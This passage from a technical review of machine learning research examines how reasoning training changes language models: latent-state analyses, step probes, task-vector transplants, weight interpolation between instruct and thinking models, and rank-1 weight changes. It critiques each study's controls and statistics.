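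Transition structure rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent evidence of reorganisation. They ran several controls on the three distilled pairs. On problems that both models in a pair solved, with five states for each model, the average run of sentences in one state grew from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 2.2 to 4.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The difference between base and reasoning models remained when they trained the encoder without favouring neighbouring sentences. Shuffling the sentences shrank the difference in run length in every setting, so the result depends on their order. These controls make it unlikely that the fitting method produced the difference.

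The rise in transition structure, however, adds little to the other two measures. Suppose a model stays in its current state with probability p, and none of the other K − 1 states has a probability above 1/K. The distance from equal probabilities is then p − 1/K. The last column of the table shows this value, calculated from the first two measures, and it is within 0.02 of every reported value. So the rise, which appears consistent across the pairs, reflects longer stays in the Llama and QwQ pairs and more states in the other two.

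A larger number of states could partly reflect longer solutions, because the benefit of a useful extra state grows in proportion to the number of sentences, while the BIC penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. This effect can't explain the longer runs in the control with five states.

### Whether the networks or the texts differ

None of the four pairs isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because three of the reasoning models are distilled and QwQ-32B had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B shows the smallest rise in transition structure, 0.05 compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for the distilled models.

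Harrasse and colleagues suggest that RLVR encourages persistent states because it rewards whole solutions, which may favour sticking to one strategy. But the distilled models were not trained with such rewards. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the effective number of states on MATH500 rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training, while persistence fell over the run. Imitation alone can therefore change the states considerably, though it doesn't always make them last longer.

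Differences in the text could also produce the result. Suppose a base model writes one sentence to set up a problem, two to calculate and one to answer, and each stage has its own state. One of the three transitions stays in the same state, so persistence is 0.33. A reasoning model might write two sentences to set up the problem, six to calculate, three to check and one to answer. Eight of its eleven transitions stay in the same state, so persistence is 0.73. A single network reading both solutions would give the same two figures.

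The controls don't rule this out. Two correct solutions to one problem can still differ greatly in length and style, and the order of the sentences is a property of the text. In addition, the table's figures for the three distilled pairs come from each network's final layer. According to the paper's appendix, the output distribution dominates activations there, so a state might mainly reflect how the next sentence is likely to begin. Averages that include middle layers are similar, though, so the choice of layer probably isn't decisive.

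Harrasse and colleagues also ran a state-swap test, in which they kept the fitted rules but shuffled which rule applied to which state. The system's predictions became worse, especially in later layers, which shows that the rules differ. But the test changes only the fitted equations, not the language model. The fitting procedure also gives each state the rule that best suits its own sentences, so shuffling the rules will almost certainly make the predictions worse.

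Another test applied the system fitted to one model to the other model's activations. On the reasoning model's activations, the base model's system had 25% less predictive fit than the reasoning model's own system. The loss in the reverse swap was 17%. The researchers take this to mean that training reorganises dynamics already present in the base model, rather than creating all of them. In this respect, their conclusion is close to the view that training reweights existing structures.

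The transplant experiment does intervene on the language model. Every 20 tokens, it matches the base model's activation to the nearest of the reasoning model's states, looks up the most likely next state, and pushes the activation towards where that next state's rule would take it. The researchers tested this on two base models, using problems that each had failed in all eight attempts. With the transplant, the models solved 22% to 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

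The 0% baseline comes from how the researchers selected the problems, and they don't report a second set of unsteered attempts. Repeated failure doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem, as with the problems that Runwal and colleagues' mid-trained model failed 16 times. If every problem in a set were equally hard, a success rate of 3% to 11% per attempt would produce all the reported scores. Some of the gain may therefore be luck on the second try. A fair test would compare the transplant with new unsteered attempts and with random pushes of the same size.

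It is also unclear how much of the reasoning model's organisation the method transfers. The most likely state for the next sentence is usually the current one. The method also acts at the final layer, so each push directly changes the scores for the next token.

### Reasoning steps that both models share

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied one of the same pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also included the instruction-tuned version. They prompted each model to begin its steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and recorded the activation just before each marker. They treated the sequence of activations as a trajectory through activation space.

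They then trained a probe for each step number to distinguish that step from all the others, and applied these probes unchanged to the other two models. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over all layers.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 99% | 91% | 87% | 88% | 92% |
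| Base | Distilled | 99% | 95% | 82% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Instruction-tuned | Base | 100% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distilled | 100% | 98% | 86% | 77% | 85% | 78% |
| Distilled | Base | 100% | 94% | 87% | 83% | 85% | 91% |
| Distilled | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 91% | 80% | 81% | 87% | 88% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains this organisation and that reasoning training mostly preserves it. Only 17 of these 36 averages are above 90%, although Sun and colleagues say most are. Accuracy at the best layer was higher, above 90% for nearly all pairs of models.

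Even the high figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each step was. If the six kinds of position were equally frequent, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time. Giving both answers equal weight in training makes that shortcut less likely, but a balanced score would still be more informative for steps 3 to 5. Step 1 is easy to recognise because its marker always follows the end of the same prompt.

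The probes don't depend entirely on the written markers. When the researchers let the instruction-tuned model answer in any format and applied the same probes at paragraph breaks and other natural boundaries, the probes were 83% to 93% accurate at the best layer. They may still detect little more than how far the model has got through the solution, which a base model would also need to represent to continue a worked solution sensibly.

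According to Sun and colleagues, reasoning training mainly causes the model to represent the end of its reasoning at earlier layers. At layer 0, a probe for the final answer was over 99% accurate in the distilled model, 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. But activations at layer 0 contain little information beyond the current token, so the probe may be more accurate on the distilled model because that model ends its reasoning with the same punctuation or line break more consistently.

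A step's number is also a much simpler property than the quality of the reasoning. In the instruction-tuned model, correct and incorrect solutions followed similar paths at first and diverged towards the end. A classifier using the late steps predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of up to 0.87. Applying the base model's version of this classifier to the distilled model would better test whether training preserved anything important to reasoning.

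### How both findings can be true

The probing study used a numbered format, which made the models' solutions more alike, and tested whether a distinction remained after training. The latent-state study let the models write in their own style and measured how long they stayed in each stage.

Training can change a network very little at each token and still change how it organises whole solutions. Suppose training leaves the way a model calculates and checks unchanged, but raises the chance that it starts a check after each calculation from 5% to 40%. Over ten calculations, the chance of at least one check rises from 40% to more than 99%. The base and reasoning models would have almost identical activations on a fixed text, but the reasoning model would spend far more time in a checking state when each model writes its own solutions.

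To separate this from a real change in processing, each model should read both models' solutions. The table shows this design for Qwen2.5-14B and its distilled version, with the average number of sentences in one state on problems both models solved.

| | Base model's solutions | Distilled model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 2.9 | Not reported |
| Distilled model reads | Not reported | 8.7 |

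If the base model's average were close to 8.7 when it read the distilled model's solutions, the text would explain the difference. If the average stayed near 2.9, the two networks would be processing the same sentences differently. All four measurements would need to use the same encoder and fitted states, because otherwise a state in one measurement might not correspond to any state in another. To learn about reinforcement learning, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on a zero-RL pair in which training had changed the base model substantially.

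Reading a solution is easier than writing one, so a second experiment should have the base model write the solution. The RL model would choose a token only where it would start a check or change approach, which is a narrower version of the hybrid model's disagreement gate. If the RL model chose every token on which the two models disagreed, the result would be its own solution. If the base model carried out the checks correctly and reached accuracy similar to the RL model's, differences at a few decision points would explain most of the gain. If it started the checks but couldn't complete them, reinforcement learning must also have changed how the model carries them out.

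## Mixing and transplanting weights between checkpoints

In the hybrid experiments, a reasoning model had to run alongside the base model and choose where to intervene. A researcher can instead subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's and add the difference to a third model, which then runs by itself. If the third model starts to behave like the trained one, it must already have contained whatever the added weights act on.

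### Task vectors and common ancestors

A task vector is the change that some training made to a model's weights, the same quantity as the Δ of a training stage:

τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

In interpolation, the researcher adds back only part of this change:

θ(λ) = θ(before) + λτ

Setting λ to 0 gives the earlier model, 1 gives the later one, and 0.5 gives their average. In a transplant, the researcher adds the change to a different model:

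θ(new) = θ(receiver) + ατ

According to *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025), the receiving model needs the same architecture as the donor, a compatible tokenizer and, ideally, the same pretrained ancestor.

A very small network shows why ancestry matters. With two hidden units, a network can compute the absolute value of x as

|x| = ReLU(1 × x) + ReLU(−1 × x)

so its hidden units have weights of 1 and −1. A second network with these weights in the opposite order computes exactly the same function. But averaging the two networks gives two weights of 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Models that started from different random weights arrange their units differently throughout, so averaging them usually fails. Models fine-tuned from one ancestor mostly keep its arrangement.

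Two models A and B have linear mode connectivity, a property that Frankle and colleagues described in 2020, if no mixture of them is much worse than the worse of the two:

loss(λθ(A) + (1 − λ)θ(B)) ≤ (the larger of loss(A) and loss(B)) + ε

for every λ from 0 to 1, where ε is small.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, argue that models with a common ancestor must have this property. Their proof comes very close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the region of low loss around the ancestor is roughly convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They also report that the weights of the two models they mixed have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, but a cosine that high is compatible with a sizeable change. A change a tenth as long as the original weights, and perpendicular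 to them, would leave a cosine of 0.995. Even the mid-training run that moved Granite's weights by 17.5% would leave about 0.985 if the change were perpendicular. The convincing evidence is that the mixed models work in their tests.

Connectivity between two models also doesn't guarantee that a transplant will work, because a transplant starts from a third model and usually ends off the line between those two. Zbeeb and colleagues cite connectivity to explain their results, but at most it makes a transplant plausible.

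### What a reasoning vector contains

Zbeeb and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models trained on the GSM8K training problems, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and subtracted one from the other:

v = θ(GRPO) − θ(SFT)

To test whether v transfers, they added it to a third model, Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size, because adding it to the SFT model would only have reproduced the GRPO model. They tested the resulting model with and without the instruction "Think step by step".

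| Benchmark | 1.5B model | With v | With v and the instruction | 7B model | With v | With v and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

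The paper's headline gains for the smaller model are 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BigBenchHard. All three reflect both the vector and the instruction, which the unmodified model never received. The vector alone added 2.6 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on HumanEval, or about four of HumanEval's 164 problems. These results come from single runs. The paper also gives the unmodified model's GSM8K score as 45.1% in one table and 45.7% in another.

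The BigBenchHard gain is larger, but the starting score of 6.7% is suspiciously low. Three of the five tasks that Zbeeb and colleagues used are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed on those and got every question wrong on the other two would score about 11%. The unmodified model probably gave many answers in a format the scoring program couldn't parse, and the vector may have partly corrected this. In the 7B model, which started at 27.3%, the vector added less than a point.

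Subtracting v from the 1.5B model lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%, a loss of nearly 12 points. Zbeeb and colleagues describe the effects of adding and subtracting as symmetric, but the loss is more than twice the largest gain. A big enough change to a model's weights in almost any direction will damage it, and they didn't try a random vector of the same length.

It is also unclear what v represents. Zbeeb and colleagues describe the GRPO model in one place as a counterpart of the SFT model and in another as "further trained" on the same data. If both models came separately from the same base, then

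v = (θ(base) + Δ(GRPO)) − (θ(base) + Δ(SFT)) = Δ(GRPO) − Δ(SFT)

so v contains the SFT change in reverse as well as the reinforcement learning change. The reversed part could easily be the larger one. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT and distillation moved weights ten to a hundred times as far as reinforcement learning did. If the SFT change were ten times as long as the GRPO change and perpendicular to it, the cosine between v and the reversed SFT change would be

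10 / √(10² + 1²) = 0.995

and v would have very little to do with reinforcement learning. Short training on GSM8K may not produce so large a difference, but the two parts would have comparable effects even if they were the same length. Subtracting v would then mean adding the SFT change, which might explain much of the 12-point loss. Since Qwen's base models are public, a researcher with both trained models could add Δ(GRPO) and −Δ(SFT) separately and see which one raises accuracy.

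### Transplanting the reinforcement learning change alone

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, remove this ambiguity by training in sequence. Their method, PaST, fine-tunes a model on a set of documents, then applies reinforcement learning on questions that the model must answer without seeing the documents. Subtracting the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it cancels the SFT change exactly:

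v = (θ(base) + Δ(SFT) + Δ(RL)) − (θ(base) + Δ(SFT)) = Δ(RL)

They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on new documents and added v. They used Qwen2.5-7B for SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the other tests. LooGLE uses documents of more than 20,000 tokens. In the tool-use test, the model was given only the tools' names and had to rely on its training to call them.

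| Test | Fine-tuned only | With v added |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| LooGLE | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| Tool use, 20 new categories | 21.9% | 32.2% |

For tool use, the reinforcement learning covered only tools related to films, yet the vector raised the success rate in all 20 other categories.

Tang and colleagues also compared the transplant with direct reinforcement learning on ten of the LooGLE test documents. Fine-tuning alone scored 32.9%, and adding v raised this to 44.6%. Direct training reached 44.0% after 75 steps and 46.2% after 100. The transplant thus worked about as well as 75 steps of training on the new documents, which is much better evidence of transfer than a small rise on a benchmark. However, GPT-4.1 both supplied the rewards for SQuAD and marked the test answers, so some of the SQuAD gain could come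 from learning to write answers that GPT-4.1 accepts.

These experiments test whether a model can recall and use facts from training, not whether it can reason at length. They show that a weight change from reinforcement learning can transfer to a model with different knowledge, but a change that produces long chains of thought might not transfer as well.

### Whether perpendicular changes are independent

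Tang and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that SFT and reinforcement learning change different parts of weight space. They measured the cosine between pairs of changes in each weight matrix and averaged the results.

| Changes compared on LooGLE | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| SFT and RL, same documents | −0.0018 |
| SFT and RL, different documents | −0.0007 and −0.0011 |
| SFT and SFT, different documents | 0.031 |
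| RL and RL, different documents | 0.026 |

A cosine near zero is unremarkable by itself, because two random vectors in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. That is 0.00003 for a billion weights and 0.0003 for a matrix of ten million.

Tang and colleagues anticipated this objection and included the last two comparisons to address it. Two changes of the same kind overlap more than chance would predict. But the weight changes from the two reinforcement learning runs, which trained the same skill on different documents, still had a cosine of only 0.026, or an angle of 88.5 degrees. Since two changes can be nearly perpendicular and still do much the same thing, the angle between SFT and reinforcement learning doesn't show that they do different things.

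They also offer a proof that perpendicular weight changes have perpendicular effects on activations, on the assumption that the layer's inputs vary equally in every direction. Suppose one change adds (x₁, x₂) to a layer's output for the input (x₁, x₂), and another adds (x₁, −x₂). As matrices, these changes have a cosine of 0. If x₁ and x₂ are centred on zero and vary equally, their effects also average out to a cosine of 0. But if x₁ has a variance of 100 and x₂ a variance of 1, the overall cosine between the effects is

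(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

so two perpendicular changes do almost the same thing. Real activations are closer to the second case, because a few coordinates dominate the residual stream.

The two changes also seem to interact. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues got 36.5% when they added v before fine-tuning on the new documents and 44.6% when they added it afterwards. If the changes were independent, the order should make little difference. They suggest that later fine-tuning moves the weights out of alignment with v.

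SFT and RLVR may still act on different parts of the weights. Tang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues, which argues that SFT mainly changes the principal directions of a weight matrix, while RLVR changes others. But showing that the two changes are independent requires measuring their effects on activations or behaviour, as well as the angles between weights.

### Between an instruct model and a thinking model

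Some developers release a model in two versions, an instruct model that answers fairly directly and a thinking model that reasons at length first. Mixing their weights is a way to shorten reasoning that takes little compute, and *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among such methods. Mixing also shows how behaviour changes along the line between the two sets of weights.

Yang and colleagues tested fixed mixtures of two pairs of models, using a method from Wu and colleagues. Both models in the Qwen3-4B pair are post-trained. In the other pair, the model they call the instruct model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its distilled 7B model, so τ for this pair is the change made by distillation. The "marker" column gives the share of answers, across five mathematics tests, that contained the special marker that opens a chain of thought.

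| Pair | λ | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Marker | Average accuracy, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 94.3% | 349 | 61.7% | 8,938 | 0% | 78.4% |
| | 0.3 | 94.0% | 383 | 67.5% | 9,708 | 0% | 81.0% |
| | 0.5 | 95.1% | 1,084 | 73.3% | 9,321 | 64% | 85.3% |
| | 0.7 | 95.4% | 1,222 | 82.5% | 13,993 | 100% | 89.9% |
| | 1 | 95.5% | 1,510 | 78.3% | 19,241 | 100% | 88.2% |
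| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 55.3% | 1,007 | 20.0% | 1,470 | 0% | 34.6% |
| | 0.3 | 85.5% | 379 | 23.3% | 3,459 | 0% | 52.0% |
| | 0.5 | 91.9% | 617 | 20.0% | 15,330 | 18% | 57.6% |
| | 0.7 | 91.2% | 902 | 36.7% | 18,693 | 79% | 66.2% |
| | 1 | 89.6% | 1,886 | 43.3% | 17,887 | 100% | 67.3% |

The Qwen3 mixtures go through roughly three stages. Up to a λ of 0.3, the model answers much like the instruct model. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it switches from never opening a chain of thought to always opening one, and accuracy rises quickly. From 0.7 to 1, the answers become longer but no more accurate. These boundaries are approximate because there are only three mixtures between the endpoints.

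A gradual change inside the model can produce a sudden switch like this. Suppose the log-odds of writing the marker rise steadily with λ, as 20 × (λ − 0.5). The chance of writing it is then 2% at a λ of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.7. A researcher who saw only the behaviour might think that a new mechanism had appeared, when a small, steady change had made one token more likely than its competitors.

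In the distilled pair, adding just 30% of the distillation change raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 85.5%, which closes 88% of the gap between the two models. The answers became much shorter and never contained the marker, so most of the distilled model's advantage on easy problems didn't depend on long reasoning. The base model may often have failed to stop or to present its answer clearly, and a small part of the change was enough to fix that. On AIME 2024, the same mixture closed only 14% of the gap.

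The marker is also a poor measure of reasoning. At λ = 0.5, the distilled pair's mixture wrote over 15,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem without using the marker, and solved no more problems than the base model.

### Choosing the mixture for each question

Since easy questions need less reasoning than hard ones, Yang and colleagues also chose λ separately for each question. One version of their method trains a small model to predict which λ will give the best accuracy with the fewest tokens. On the Qwen3 pair, this version averaged 91.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the thinking model, and used 29% fewer tokens. A fixed λ of 0.7 reached 89.9% with 27% fewer tokens, so about half of the accuracy gain came from mixing the models and half from choosing λ for each question.

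They justify the approach with a theorem that accuracy never falls as λ rises. It assumes that the thinking model is at least as likely as the instruct model to solve every question. It then writes the mixture's chance of success as a straight line plus a deviation δ:

p(λ) = λ × p(thinking) + (1 − λ) × p(instruct) + δ(λ)

Accuracy can't fall as long as δ changes by less, per unit of λ, than the average gap between the two models. For the Qwen3 pair, that gap is 9.8 points.

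Their own results violate this condition. At a λ of 0.7, the straight line predicts 85.3%, but the mixture scored 89.9%, so δ is 4.6 points. Since δ must return to 0 at a λ of 1, it falls by an average of about 15 points per unit of λ. It also rose by about 13 points per unit between 0.5 and 0.7. The final fall in accuracy comes mostly from the small AIME tests, so it could be chance. But the distilled pair's accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 problems also fell, from 91.9% at a λ of 0.5 to 89.6% at 1, so using more of the thinking model's weights doesn't always improve accuracy.

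In *ThinkSwitch*, Saini and Pandey (2026) used mixing to pass new training from the Qwen3-4B instruct model to the thinking model. They repeatedly trained the instruct model on the thinking model's final answers to 15 competition problems, leaving out the reasoning, and then mixed it back into the thinking model. The thinking model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 14 to 22 of 30 problems. This is a very small test, but it fits the other evidence that changes made in one descendant of a model can work in another.

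### How much of the change is needed

Training changes nearly every weight matrix in a model, and Cai and colleagues asked how much of each change matters. They used singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a matrix as a sum of simple parts, from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has rank 1. When the matrix receives an activation x, the first part adds

σ₁ × (v₁ · x) × u₁

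to the output. It measures how strongly x points along the direction v₁ and adds a proportional amount of u₁. A rank-1 change is therefore a connection from one direction to another, the kind of change that might link an existing signal for an error to the start of a correction.

Cai and colleagues kept only the largest rank-1 part of the change to each weight matrix and added it to the base model. In models trained with several reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, this came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model and sometimes exceeded it. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more parts. Mukherjee and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights, but that alone doesn't imply that one part per matrix would work this well. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has very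 few non-zero entries but needs all of its rank-1 parts.

The result is striking, but the abstract overstates it by saying that the rank-1 change recovers over 99% of performance gains. That figure is relative accuracy, the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-1 model that scores 79.2% has a relative accuracy of 99% but has recovered 96% of the gain. The base model in this example already has a relative accuracy of 75%.

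Cai and colleagues also enlarged the part they kept until it was as long as the whole change. If the largest part accounted for a tenth of the squared length, this would make it about three times as strong as in the trained model. Their experiment therefore shows that a strengthened change in one direction per matrix is enough, but not that the rest of the change did nothing. Other large parts, tested individually, also improved reasoning, though less than the largest.

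The contrast with SFT could be due to the much larger size of the SFT changes rather than the training method. A very short SFT run might also produce a change that one part can mostly reproduce.

Cai and colleagues also found that the largest part of the weight change developed predictably during training. By extrapolating the final change from early checkpoints, they made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept over 96% of the fully trained model's performance. This suggests that much of the later training strengthened a change that had already begun.

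Researchers can also restrict the change to rank 1 from the start, by training a small adapter and leaving the original weights fixed. A successful adapter shows that a rank-1 change can produce the behaviour, but the restriction may have forced a different solution from the one unrestricted training reaches.

### What a successful transplant supports

The rank-1 formula shows that the added connection has a useful effect only if something in the receiver's activations corresponds to v₁ and a later layer responds to u₁. A change that works in a model that never went through reinforcement learning must therefore act on structures the model already had. PaST is good evidence of this for recalling and using documents, because its receivers had only gone through SFT on the new material.

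A change that transplants successfully may still do something complicated. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with about seven large weight matrices in each, so keeping one part per matrix still leaves around 200 new connections. Later connections act on the results of earlier ones, so together they could carry out a computation that none performs alone. Even a single connection could have complicated effects if it triggered a long process the model could already carry out.

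Nor does a transplant show that the base model's old dispositions remain. The experiments measured accuracy and length, and a change that improved both could also have disabled other behaviour. Subtracting the change from the trained model doesn't settle this either:

θ(after) − τ = θ(before)

The subtraction restores the old weights, so the old behaviour would return whatever the training did, even if the trained model had lost it completely.

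Transplants could help show when a model acquired the structures that reinforcement learning uses. With Runwal and colleagues' checkpoints, a researcher could take the weight change that reinforcement learning made to a mid-trained model and add it to the original base model. As a control, the researcher could instead add a random change of the same length to each matrix. If the real change raised the base model's mathematics accuracy, at least some of the structures it acts on would predate mid-training. If it failed there but worked in a second model given similar mid-training from the same base, mid-training would probably have built those structures.
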